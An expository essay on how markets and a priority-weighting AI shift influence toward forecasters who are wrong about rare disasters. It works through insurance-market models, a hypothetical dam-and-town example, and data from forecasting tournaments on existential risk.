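| 1 | 36.3% | 4.8% | 6.0% | 35.5% |
| 2 | 15.4% | 0.1% | 2.9% | 19.3% |
| 3 | 4.4% | under 0.1% | 1.4% | 9.6% |

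Even if the pessimists are right, the most likely single outcome is that the optimists end up richer than they started. There is a 79% chance of at most one disaster, in which case optimists who started with 10% of the wealth would still have at least 6%. At the average rate, their share of consumption would take about 300 years to fall from 10% to 1%.

Some of this slowness comes from the groups' high risk aversion. In *Three Essays in Macroeconomics and Finance*, Li (2022) derived the corresponding rule for traders with log utility. With the same beliefs, log traders who began with 10% of the wealth would have about 20% after 50 years without a disaster, but only 1.4% if there had been one disaster.

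The price of risk depends on the optimists' share of wealth. If they start with 10%, the equity premium falls gradually from 2.7% to 2.4% over 50 years without a disaster, and to 2.0% after 120. When a disaster happens, the premium jumps because the optimists can no longer afford to sell as much insurance. Insurance is therefore cheapest after a long calm and becomes more expensive just after a disaster, even though in this version the true risk is constant and nobody's beliefs change.

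Li warns against reading much into the wealth changes that follow a crash. Investors who held few shares in 2008 or 2020 might think they had been right, but they could still lose out in the long run.

### Why the market is so slow to punish this error

Errors about ordinary growth can be much more expensive than errors about disasters. In another example from Chen and colleagues, there are no disasters, and yearly growth averages 2.5% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. One group knows this, while the other expects average growth of zero. Even if the mistaken group starts with 99% of the wealth, it has a 92.4% chance of holding less than 1% after 50 years.

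The difference comes from how much information each year provides. When two forecasts of a normally distributed quantity are d standard deviations apart and one of them is right, the wrong one loses d²/2 nats per observation on average. Here the forecasts are 1.25 standard deviations apart, so the wrong group loses 0.78 nats a year. The disaster optimists lose only 0.032 if the pessimists are right, about one twenty-fourth as much.

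The comparison is a bit unfair, though, because expecting no growth in an economy that grows by 2.5% a year is a very big mistake. If the wrong group expected 2% growth instead, it would lose 0.031 nats a year, almost exactly as much as the disaster optimists, so some errors about growth also lead to slow losses. Rare events are peculiar in that a forecaster can be wrong by a factor of 17 and lose no more than someone who is half a percentage point out on growth.

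Statisticians would also have trouble correcting the optimists. Chen and colleagues point out that 100 years without a disaster would not rule out a rate of 3% a year at the 5% significance level. This case is borderline. At a 3% rate, the chance of a century without a disaster is 4.98%, so a one-sided test would just reject the rate and a two-sided test would not. Lower rates are much harder to exclude. The chance of a disaster-free century is 18% if the pessimists are right and 90% if the optimists are, so observing one should multiply a neutral observer's odds in favour of the optimists by only about five.

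Careful people can also disagree because they use different data. The pessimists' 1.7% comes from the economist Robert Barro's count of major economic declines in 35 countries during the twentieth century. Someone who thinks the United States is special might use only American data. Chen and colleagues found only three years between 1890 and 2008 in which American consumption per person fell by more than 5%, and the average fall was 7.3%, compared with about 30% implied by Barro's data. Pooling countries gives more disasters, but many of the European ones happened during the two world wars, so they are hardly independent.

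### When both groups are wrong

So far one group has been right. In *Affine Disagreement and Asset Pricing* (2010), Chen, Joslin and Tran note that their method is easy to modify for a market where nobody is. With equal patience and the same risk aversion, the survival index leaves only relative entropy to separate the two groups. For an event with a true yearly rate of a and a forecaster who believes the rate is b, the relative entropy per year is

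a · ln(a/b) − a + b.

This is what the two-outcome formula used for the pump becomes when the event is rare. The easiest way to understand it is to compare the forecaster with a log trader who knows the true rate. Each quiet year changes the log odds between them by b − a in the accurate trader's favour, and each disaster changes them by ln(a/b). Disasters occur at an average rate of a per year, so adding the two effects over an average year gives the formula.

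Suppose the true rate is 1.7%. A complacent group believes that it is 0.1%, and an alarmed group believes that it is 8%.

| Group | Effect of quiet years, in nats a year | Effect of disasters, in nats a year | Net loss, in nats a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complacent (0.1%) | gains 0.016 | loses 0.048 | 0.032 |
| Alarmed (8%) | loses 0.063 | gains 0.026 | 0.037 |

The complacent group forecasts more accurately and takes over in the long run, even though it underestimates the disaster rate by a factor of 17 and the alarmed group overestimates it by a factor of less than 5.

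Li describes how each kind of error loses money. Optimists hold more risky assets and earn higher returns until a crash wipes out the gains. Their buying also pushes up the price of those assets, which lowers their returns. Pessimists do well in crashes but earn too little the rest of the time.

The complacent group would win extremely slowly. Suppose both groups have log utility and start equally rich. (With a risk aversion of 4, the alarmed group's beliefs would imply an infinite value for the stock market under the assumptions of Chen and colleagues.) The complacent group gains 0.079 nats on the alarmed group each year and loses 4.38 in a disaster, so it needs about 55 years to recover from one, and disasters are 59 years apart on average. Its net advantage is therefore only 0.0045 nats a year. By the (s/d)² rule for near-ties, the accumulated advantage would take about 16,000 years to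 match the noise. After a century, the complacent group has a 49% chance of being ahead.

A small change in the true rate would also reverse the result, because at 1.9% a year the alarmed group would be closer to the truth. Nobody could tell 1.7% from 1.9% using a few centuries of data, so in practice neither group could know which of them the market would favour.

Two groups can also be wrong about different kinds of disaster. In one example from Chen and colleagues, one group expects a disaster in 1.7% of years and is 99% sure that any disaster will cut consumption by 40%. The other expects a disaster in 4.2% of years and is 99% sure that any disaster will cut consumption by 30%. Each group sells the other insurance against the disaster it considers unlikely. Measured under the first group's beliefs, the equity premium would be 4.6% if either group owned all the wealth, but it falls below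 2% when the second group owns between 9% and 99% of it.

A forecaster's relative entropy is the sum of its relative entropies for each kind of disaster, so fearing one kind does not make up for almost ruling out another. Suppose that 30% falls actually happen at a rate of 2% a year and 40% falls at a rate of 1%. The group that fears the larger falls then has a relative entropy of 0.077 nats a year, nearly all of it because it puts the rate of 30% falls at only 0.017%. The other group's relative entropy is 0.029 nats a year.

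### Too high costs more than too low

The complacent group has an advantage because, in general, a forecaster who overestimates the true rate by some factor loses more than one who underestimates it by the same factor. The gap widens quickly as the factor grows. With a true rate of 1.7%, the losses are as follows.

| Factor | Rate if too low | Loss, in nats a year | Rate if too high | Loss, in nats a year |
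|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85% | 0.003 | 3.4% | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.34% | 0.014 | 8.5% | 0.041 |
| 10 | 0.17% | 0.024 | 17% | 0.114 |
| 17 | 0.10% | 0.032 | 28.9% | 0.224 |

Overestimating the risk of disaster costs forecasters money in every quiet year. A log trader who believes the rate is 8% spends about 8% of the money they stake each year on claims that pay only in a disaster, and one who believes it is 16% spends twice as much. They profit when a disaster comes, but doubling the believed rate raises their log return in that year by only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Because disasters are rare, this gain averages about 0.012 nats a year, while the extra spending on claims lowers their log return by 0.08 nats a year.

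Forecasters who underestimate the disaster rate lose only when disaster strikes, and their loss depends on the logarithm of their error. Lowering their estimate from 0.1% to 0.05% makes them lose another 0.69 nats per disaster, or about 0.012 nats a year. A forecaster who puts the rate at one in a million, 17,000 times too low, loses 0.149 nats a year, the same as one who puts it at 21%, about 12 times too high.

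The asymmetry reverses when we measure errors in percentage points, as with the pump forecasts of 0.1% and 1.9%. Factors are probably the more natural measure for rare risks, because people tend to disagree about whether something happens once in 60 years or once in 1,000.

Li proved that an uncertain forecaster minimizes expected loss by forecasting the ordinary average of the possible rates, weighted by their probabilities. The table does not show that such a forecaster should guess low, because it holds the true rate fixed. The forecaster has to consider several possible rates, and the losses are larger when the true rate is high.

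For example, suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.34% or 8.5%. A forecast of 1.7% is wrong by a factor of five either way and has an expected loss of 0.038 nats a year. The average, 4.42%, has an expected loss of 0.023, even though it is 13 times too high if the lower rate is true. For a given true rate, an underestimate loses less than an overestimate by the same factor, but someone who doesn't know the rate and wants to survive in the market should still lean toward the higher estimate.

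### Missing insurance and different preferences

Few people can buy a contract that pays out if the national economy collapses. According to Dieckmann (2011), in *Rare Event Risk and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, investors without such contracts insure themselves indirectly through the stock and money markets. For example, a pessimist can hold fewer shares and lend more. Li showed that when log traders can trade only shares and a safe bond, one who knows the true disaster rate still drives out one who is permanently wrong about it, because log traders' beliefs don't affect how much they save.

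The result is more sensitive to preferences. In Chen and colleagues' model, one number, γ, sets both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. Recursive preferences separate the two. *Optimists, Pessimists, and the Stock Market* (Branger, Konermann and Schlag, 2016) gives both groups in that economy recursive preferences, leaving risk aversion at 4 but making people six times as willing to shift consumption between periods. In the paper's simulations, the optimists took over in the long run, although the pessimists had the correct disaster rate.

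The same thing happened in Branger and colleagues' own model, where a disaster lowers expected growth by three percentage points and growth then gradually recovers. The pessimists correctly believe that such disasters happen once in 50 years on average, while the optimists believe they happen once in 1,000. If the pessimists start with half of all consumption, their average share falls to about 35% after 50 years when insurance is available and to 25% when it isn't. The pessimists pay premiums in most years. With these preferences, they also consume more now and save less because they expect more disasters.

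Branger, Konermann and Schlag (2020), in *Optimists and Pessimists in (In)Complete Markets*, found that a lack of insurance makes little difference when disasters reduce consumption directly, because trading shares is almost as good as trading insurance. It matters more when disasters reduce growth, because shares also carry other large risks, and a pessimist who sells them to avoid disasters also gives up the reward for bearing those risks.

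## An AI whose principals disagree about a rare catastrophe

In Chen and colleagues' insurance market, the optimists could keep their wealth for a very long time despite being wrong about disasters, but they and the other group disagreed about little else. An AI's principals will probably disagree about many things, and Ada lost control of the pump through her error about deliveries alone. Similarly, a principal who is right about everyday events but badly wrong about a catastrophe could end up making the decisions about it. An invented example shows how easily this can happen.

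### A reservoir with two principals

Olga owns a hydroelectric dam, and Paul represents the town below it. One AI runs the reservoir for both under a Pareto optimal plan that starts with equal priority weights. Every day it observes whether electricity costs more in the evening than in the morning, and whether a flood comes down the valley. The two events are independent, and neither principal revises their beliefs.

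| Event | True chance per day | Olga's belief | Paul's belief | Olga's relative entropy, in nats | Paul's relative entropy, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening price is higher | 60% | 60% | 55% | 0 | 0.00509 |
| Flood | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00036 | 0 |

Floods come about once in 27 years, but Olga thinks they come once in 2,700. Paul still loses 14 times as much per day from his five-point error about electricity prices as Olga does from her hundredfold error about floods. He would lose as much as she does if his error about prices were only 1.3 points. If the AI observed a thousand independent events like the price comparison every day, an error of 0.04 points on each would be enough to match her loss.

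Olga would be the closer forecaster even if she put the daily chance of a flood at one in 10^26 instead of one in a million. For Paul to be closer, floods would have to come about nine times as often while he was still right about them and Olga still said one in a million.

A day without a flood adds an average of 0.0052 nats to Olga's log odds over Paul. About 2% of that comes from the absence of a flood, and the rest from electricity prices. A flood subtracts 4.6 nats, dividing her odds by 100.

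| Days | Olga's typical lead with no flood, in nats | Her typical lead after one flood, in nats | Chance of no flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | −4.1 | 99% |
| 890 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 91% |
| 2,000 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 51.9 | 47.3 | 37% |

Luck with prices makes these leads vary, but their standard deviation after 10,000 days is only about 10 nats, so Paul has practically no chance of being ahead. Like Ned, he could still sign the agreement expecting to gain influence, and his expected gain would be 0.0055 nats a day.

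One objection is that Paul would notice his mistake about prices, since he gets evidence about it every day. If he started with no opinion about the chance and learned it from experience, as Jun did with the coin, he would lose only about 3.9 nats on prices over 10,000 days and regain an average of 3.6 on floods. In the 37% of runs without a flood, Olga would still lead by about 4.9 nats. The example therefore works only if Paul has an everyday error that his models can't correct, like Hana's. That seems reasonable to assume of anyone who has to forecast everything an AI's sensors record. But Olga would have such errors too, and there is no general reason to expect hers to be smaller.

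### What high stakes can do

Nothing so far depends on how much damage a flood does. Stakes enter the formula through the other factor, expected utility.

Suppose the AI can keep the reservoir partly empty so that it can absorb a flood. Olga then loses 1 unit of utility a day from the lost electricity. If a flood comes when the reservoir is full, Paul loses a million units and Olga loses nothing. By Paul's beliefs, the precaution is worth 100 units a day, so the AI takes it if it starts with equal weights on Olga and Paul. It stops when Olga's weight is more than 100 times Paul's.

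At the average rate this takes about 890 days, and the chance that a flood has come by then is only about 8.5%. In eight runs out of ten, it takes roughly 350 to 1,600 days. If a flood comes soon afterwards, the AI will resume the precaution for a while. After about 1,770 quiet days, one flood is typically no longer enough to make it do so, and after 10,000 it would take eleven in quick succession.

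| Value of the precaution to Paul, as a multiple of its cost to Olga | Days until the AI stops taking it | Chance of a flood by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 440 | 4% |
| 100 | 890 | 8.5% |
| 10,000 | 1,770 | 16% |
| 1 million | 2,660 | 23% |
| 1 billion | 3,990 | 33% |

Higher stakes delay the change but don't prevent it. Log odds grow in proportion to time, while the delay grows only with the logarithm of the stakes, so making the flood ten times as bad extends the precaution by about 440 days. To last 10,000 quiet days, the precaution would have to be worth about 10^22 times its cost. A larger starting weight for Paul has the same effect as higher stakes, because the AI multiplies the two. Critch warned that principals may have an incentive to exaggerate how much the AI's decisions matter to them. In this example, a tenfold exaggeration would gain Paul about 440 more days of precaution.

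Olga's control can be bad for Olga as well. Suppose she would also lose half a million units in a flood. She believes the precaution saves her half a unit a day on average and takes one unit a day from her, so she still opposes it, and the AI drops it after about 1,020 days. Given the true chance of a flood, it would have saved her 50 units a day on average.

The problem does not depend on conflicting interests either. Suppose both principals want the AI to minimise the same total cost, where a flood costs a million units and the precaution costs 2. The AI averages their flood forecasts, weighted by priority. At equal weights the average is about 1 in 20,000, so the precaution is worthwhile. Once Olga's priority is more than 98 times the other principal's, the average falls below 2 in a million and the AI stops taking the precaution, even though it is worth 50 times its cost at the true chance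 of a flood.

Other ways of combining the forecasts would give different answers. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) argues that the right rule depends on where the numbers come from. Averaging is correct when one of several accounts applies and nobody knows which. Multiplying the odds is correct when the sources have independent evidence and started from the same even odds. If both had started from a low probability, multiplying would count that low probability twice. At equal weights, a geometric average of Olga's and Paul's odds gives a flood chance of 1 in 100,000, which justifies the precaution, while multiplying the odds gives 1 in 10 billion, which does not. Under all these rules a flood tomorrow is unlikely, and Tammet and colleagues point out that a test of yes-or-no accuracy at a threshold of one half can hide such differences.

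Real weather forecasts that are about equally accurate can also differ in usefulness. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared a conventional weather model with a machine-learning one over Europe in 2021. At 15 days ahead, they predicted temperature about equally well. Raeth and Ludwig then simulated a decision about whether to protect crops from frost. Compared with the conventional model, the machine-learning model led to costs up to 15% lower for crops that only severe cold would kill, and up to 11% higher for more delicate ones. The cost functions were plausible but invented, though the change in ranking doesn't depend on the exact figures.

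Statisticians have begun to respond to this. According to *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026), most research on combining forecasts focuses on accuracy, with limited attention to the decisions that follow, but some newer methods choose the weights to reduce inventory costs. An AI that follows the priority-weight theorem cannot choose its weights this way.

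### A catastrophe that ends everything

Paul regained some weight whenever a flood came. But if he and Olga disagree, by the same numbers, about an event that would kill everyone and destroy the AI, no update follows the event. An AI that is still running has seen only days without the event, and each of those days has moved weight toward whoever thought the event less likely.

With floods, Paul had a 63% chance of being ahead on the flood evidence alone after 10,000 days. With a terminal catastrophe he has no such chance, because he is behind until it happens and nobody is left afterward.

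But survival alone shifts weight slowly. If Olga and Paul agreed about everything else, 10,000 days without a catastrophe would multiply the ratio of her weight to his by only 2.7. A factor of 100 would take about 46,500 days, and if Paul is right, the AI has a 1% chance of lasting that long. A surviving AI will therefore seldom have gone far wrong because of survival alone. In the full example, nearly all the damage still comes from electricity prices.

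Some philosophers doubt that survival should count as evidence. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people systematically underestimate how often observer-destroying catastrophes happen, because nobody can find one in their own past. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) similarly pointed out in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that observers can only find that their own species has survived. If Olga and Paul both accepted a strong version of this argument, each might give survival a probability of one, and quiet days would leave their weights unchanged.

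Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, even if we could not easily have had any other. In his main example, a volcano erupts before each generation with an unknown chance p, and life survives each eruption with a known chance q. After n generations and k eruptions, all survived, the probability of the whole history is proportional to

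p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k) · q^k.

The factor q^k is the same for every value of p, so the best-fitting value is still k/n, the observed frequency. Thomas compares this to a man who flips a coin to measure its bias while his dog sometimes barks at heads. If the dog happens not to bark, the man should estimate the bias as he would without a dog.

In the volcano example, survivors tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but their survival is itself evidence of a low rate. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel. The arithmetic seems right to me, and it means that the AI makes no error when it shifts weight to Olga after each quiet day.

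 The difficulty is that the evidence can never turn against her while there is still time to act on it.

Paul's side of the bet also has an odd payoff. Critch illustrates the theorem with Alice, who is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob, who is 80% sure that they won't. Alice asks the AI to favour her values if the Horsemen appear and Bob's if they don't. Both like the deal, but if the Horsemen leave nothing behind, Alice will have won control of an AI that can do very little for her.

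We can still use the formula to understand such a disagreement if we treat it as a difference in patience. Paul thinks there is only a 37% chance that the world will last 10,000 days, so he is willing to give up a lot of influence over distant days for a little more now. An AI would shift its priorities in the same way for a principal who expected no catastrophe but had a discount factor of 0.9999. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) studies an AI that adds up the discounted payoffs of principals with different discount factors. In such a sum, the most patient principal's payoffs come to dominate later decisions.

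People who bet on the end of the world use the same timing. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears that AI will destroy humanity. Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030 (Caplan 2017). *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026) announced a second bet on the same terms with Greg Colbourn, for $250 now against $500 later. Ignoring interest, the pessimist comes out ahead on average if the chance of the end by 2030 is above 50%. The money is useful to the pessimist only if they spend it in time, and the optimist has to trust them to repay it if the world goes on.

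Survival can be strong evidence when the disagreement is about the near future. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn's opponent puts the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million. Colbourn expected artificial general intelligence within five years and gave it about a 90% chance of leading to doom. If doom would follow promptly, five years of survival should multiply the opponent's weight relative to Colbourn's by about ten.

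A catastrophe that kills everyone would kill Olga too, which limits the harm of her error. She would support any daily precaution that cost less than a millionth of what she stood to lose. If Paul had as much to lose, he would support any that cost less than a ten-thousandth. They would therefore disagree only about precautions that cost between those two amounts. But that range could easily include the expensive measures, and it widens as her estimate of the risk falls.

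### Near misses

Paul's position improves if the river often comes close to flooding. Suppose there are 20 near floods for every flood, and Olga thinks both are a hundred times rarer than they are. She then loses 0.0076 nats a day, more than Paul loses on prices, and in the long run he takes over. About 13 near floods per flood would make them level. Even with 20, the drift takes around 24 years to match the noise.

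The survivable eruptions in Thomas's example serve the same purpose. He assumes a "potentially omnicidal" event has a 10% chance of ending life on Earth, so there are nine survivable events for each fatal one. With Olga's and Paul's numbers, nine survivable events would be slightly too few.

Near misses help Paul only if Olga fails to predict them. She might agree with him that the water gets dangerously high on one day in 100, but think that it then overtops the dam only one time in 10,000, when the true figure is one in 100. Each time the water gets that high and recedes without overtopping the dam, she gains 0.01 nats on him. Someone who treats every averted accident as proof that the safeguards work will therefore gain influence from near misses until the safeguards fail.

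### When everyday events reveal the danger

Olga's error about floods might also show up in her ordinary forecasts. Suppose the AI measures the river every day, the levels follow a normal distribution, and a flood is a level 3.72 standard deviations above the mean. Olga could arrive at one in a million by having the mean right but believing the spread is 22% smaller than it is. She then loses 0.071 nats a day on the river readings, and Paul's odds over her pass 100 to 1 in about ten weeks. The odds shift this quickly because Paul's model is good for ordinary river levels as well as floods, and the AI gets a new reading every day.

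If Olga is right about ordinary river levels and wrong only about extreme ones, the daily readings don't help him. Forecasters often seem to be less reliable about extremes than about ordinary conditions. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) tested three kinds of model on wind speeds in the United Kingdom, from simple statistical formulas to neural networks that generate whole distributions. None gave reliable probabilities for extreme winds, and making the models more flexible did not fix this. Changing what the models were trained to optimise improved the forecasts of extreme winds but worsened those of common wind speeds.

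Because of that trade-off, under belief-based selection a principal who wanted influence and had to choose one model to give the AI would usually do better with the one that was more accurate about common winds.

### Choosing which observations count

The AI could also ignore electricity prices and update the weights only on whether a flood came. Paul would then gain an average of 0.00036 nats a day. He would eventually win, but at that rate he would need about 35 years to reach odds of 100 to 1. After 27 years, there would still be a 37% chance that no flood had come and Olga was ahead. The principals would also have to agree beforehand on which observations to leave out, and Olga would have little reason to agree.

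Judging the principals only on the days when a flood came would be a serious mistake, because it would not penalize false alarms. A third principal who gave a 50% chance of a flood every day would gain a factor of 5,000 over Paul with each flood.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated observations. One forecaster used all the available information correctly, while an "extremist" added a large constant to the same forecasts. The extremist's average error over all the observations was 2.51, against 0.64 for the first forecaster. Among roughly the highest 5% of observations, however, the extremist's average error was lower, at 1.16 against 1.35. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that forecasters who know they will be judged only after a crisis have an incentive to exaggerate its probability.

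Giving floods extra weight, while still counting quiet days, causes a milder version of the same problem. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) calls the log score the natural criterion for combining forecasts by likelihood, but notes that simply weighting it makes it improper. If the AI counted each flood a hundred times, a principal who believed the chance of a flood was 1 in 10,000 would get the best expected score by reporting about 1 in 100. Lerch and colleagues recommend weighted scores that remain proper, which must be constructed more carefully.

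### A short horizon

Olga needs time to gain control. Under a one-year agreement, she would typically finish with odds of about 7 to 1, and she would have a little over a one-in-ten chance of passing 100 to 1 at any point. The AI would therefore probably keep the reservoir partly empty all year.

Decisions that the AI makes once and early are safer for the same reason. If the only possible precaution were a permanent spillway, and the AI had to decide in the first week whether to build it, Paul's weight would still be close to Olga's. The AI would build the spillway because of his concern, and it would keep protecting the town long after he had lost his influence.

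A series of one-year agreements would help Paul only if each began with fresh weights. If each agreement inherited the previous one's weights, the AI would in effect have a long horizon again and would typically stop taking the precaution during the third year. Critch and Russell note that such deals depend on the principals' willingness to uphold them once the implicit bets have been settled. By the third year, Paul would have good reason to refuse to renew, and Olga would have good reason to refuse to reset the weights.

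## Human forecasters in a laboratory market and in a tournament on catastrophes

Olga, the dam owner, was exactly right about electricity prices and wrong about floods by a factor of a hundred. Her case would matter less if people like her were rare, because an AI that rewards accuracy about everyday events would then mostly give control to people who also judge catastrophes well. Evidence on this comes from a laboratory market and a large forecasting tournament.

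### A market built on the Monty Hall problem

Kendall and Oprea (2018), in *Are biased beliefs fit to survive?*, tested market selection on human subjects. Each subject divided their wealth between consumption and two securities whose values depended on the Monty Hall problem, a hard reasoning puzzle. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, then opens one of the other doors to show that it is empty. The contestant's door still has a one in three chance of hiding the prize, so the remaining door has a two in three chance, but many people are sure that the chances are now equal.

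That would be an expensive mistake in a betting market. Suppose one ticket pays if the prize is behind the contestant's door and another pays if it is behind the remaining door. A log trader who thinks the chances are equal loses an average of 0.057 nats a round to an equally patient trader who knows the correct probabilities. If they start with the same wealth, the accurate trader is typically about 17 times as rich after 50 rounds.

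But a trader with worse beliefs can still win by saving more, as the optimist did in the market with a single asset. If the accurate trader here leaves 90% of their wealth in the market each round, the mistaken trader can keep up by leaving in about 95%. Market selection therefore depends partly on whether people with biased beliefs also over-invest.

In the main version of Kendall and Oprea's experiment, by contrast, most subjects formed severely biased beliefs and consumed too much, while the minority with unbiased beliefs consumed close to the optimal amount. In the ticket example, a mistaken trader who keeps only 80% of their wealth in the market loses a further 0.118 nats a round, twice the loss from the false belief. Both errors move wealth toward the accurate trader, and Kendall and Oprea interpret the link between the errors as strong support for market selection.

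The finding is mildly reassuring about people like Olga, since subjects who got one thing right tended to get another right too. But the experiment included no rare disaster. Both outcomes of the Monty Hall problem are common, and the puzzle has a provable answer. Subjects who reason carefully about it may be no better than others at estimating how often dams overflow.

Later experiments suggest that the choice of puzzle matters. In *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea studied betting markets, auctions and committees in which people could choose how heavily to take part. Some errors shrank a great deal because the people who made them held back, while others had as much effect as before, or more. Much of the difference depended on whether the people who were right were also more confident. In some tasks they were, but in others biased people were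 just as confident.

An AI's principals can't abstain in this way. A doubtful principal can at most supply less extreme probabilities, which helps only if the principal doubts the estimates that are in fact wrong.

### Forecasts for the rest of the century

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years). It defines a catastrophe as more than 10% of the world's people dying within five years. In its survey from May and June 2026, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly.

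The survey also asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster put the probability at 70%, slightly above the median expert's 62%, and the public put it at 35%.

The superforecasters and experts have moved closer together on how much AI will matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that the same people gave about nine months apart, on a ten-level scale of technological importance. The superforecasters' average expectation for AI in 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap.

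Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet. The institute's older forecasts are more useful for comparing everyday accuracy with views on catastrophe, because some of their questions now have answers.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, along with dozens of shorter-run questions, and they could earn money by persuading each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives the medians:

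| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear weapons. This suggests that the estimates partly reflect a general outlook, since the pattern would be odd if they came mainly from knowledge of each subject.

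Hardly anyone changed their mind during four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that the sides would have moved closer if the participants had been Bayesians weighing the evidence. They think participants more likely looked for confirmation of what they already believed, since nobody expects to be embarrassed by a forecast for 2100. Participants who argued most strongly that AI is dangerous made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

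The experts were an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. A different set of experts might well have given lower numbers.

The wording of the question can also matter more than who answers it. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public, people who estimated extinction risk as odds gave figures about a million times lower than people who used percentages. By comparison, Olga and Paul's estimates about floods differed by a factor of a hundred. One of the institute's staff, replying to comments on its announcement, thought that the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible. Even so, the effect is worrying for an AI that takes its principals' probabilities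 as given.

### Thirty-eight answers

By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. On those questions, the superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts working in their own fields. This counts against the idea that good short-run forecasters worry less about extinction, even though the institute recruited the superforecasters for their short-run accuracy and they gave the lower estimates.

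The institute then compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of the long-run risk of catastrophe. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concludes that short-run accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-run estimates to trust.

A weak relationship could have gone undetected. With 169 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and luck on 38 questions adds noise to each person's measured accuracy, which pulls any real correlation toward zero. The participants most and least worried about AI also largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, so those indicators did little to separate the two groups.

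Suppose two principals want the same things from an AI, but one puts the chance of extinction at 6% and the other at 1%. At equal weights, the AI uses the average, 3.5%. If belief-based selection then shifts influence according to accuracy on everyday questions, and that accuracy has zero correlation with views on extinction, the AI is equally likely to end up near 6% or near 1%. Selection doesn't change the AI's caution on average, but it leaves the AI relying on one person's opinion, chosen for reasons unrelated to extinction.

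The tournament also shows how much accuracy is lost when that happens. On the 38 questions, the median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

None of this establishes who is right about extinction. The complaints that the risk-lovers and the pessimists make about each other are equally untested, and some people doubt that they can be tested. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction caused by AI is so unlike anything in the past that nobody can estimate its odds by induction. If so, a good record on ordinary questions doesn't qualify a forecaster to answer this one. But an AI that follows the priority-weight formula still needs a number from each principal, and will act on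 whatever numbers they give.

The institute is also testing whether people who are good at predicting what other participants will say are more reliable. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every kind of catastrophe. This result is hard to interpret, because someone with typical opinions can do well just by assuming that others agree.

### A mathematics contest against a century of survival

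The Forecasting Research Institute also published the probabilities that each group gave to four outcomes in AI. We can use these to calculate how an AI would have shifted influence between two principals, one with the experts' views and one with the superforecasters'.

| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Change in the experts' odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | × 2.3 |
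| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | × 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | × 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | × 3.7 |

(The first three are tests for language models.) Multiplying the likelihood ratios for the four outcomes raises the odds of the principal with the experts' views by a factor of about 65, which would increase that principal's influence from half to more than 98%. This somewhat overstates the shift, because all four outcomes reflect the same surprise, that AI improved faster than people expected. A superforecaster who had seen the first outcome would have raised their forecasts for the rest.

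If humanity survives to 2100, the principal who put extinction at 1% will have given that outcome a probability of 99%, and the one who put it at 6% will have given it 94%. The ratio of their weights will then change by a factor of 1.05. A single question about a mathematics contest moves the log odds about 25 times as far as survival would.

Here the everyday evidence favours the more worried principal, the reverse of what happened at the reservoir. Other questions, such as those about green technology, would have favoured the superforecasters, who were too optimistic but less so than the experts. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. An AI that scored its principals on energy questions instead of mathematics could have put the less worried one in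 charge.

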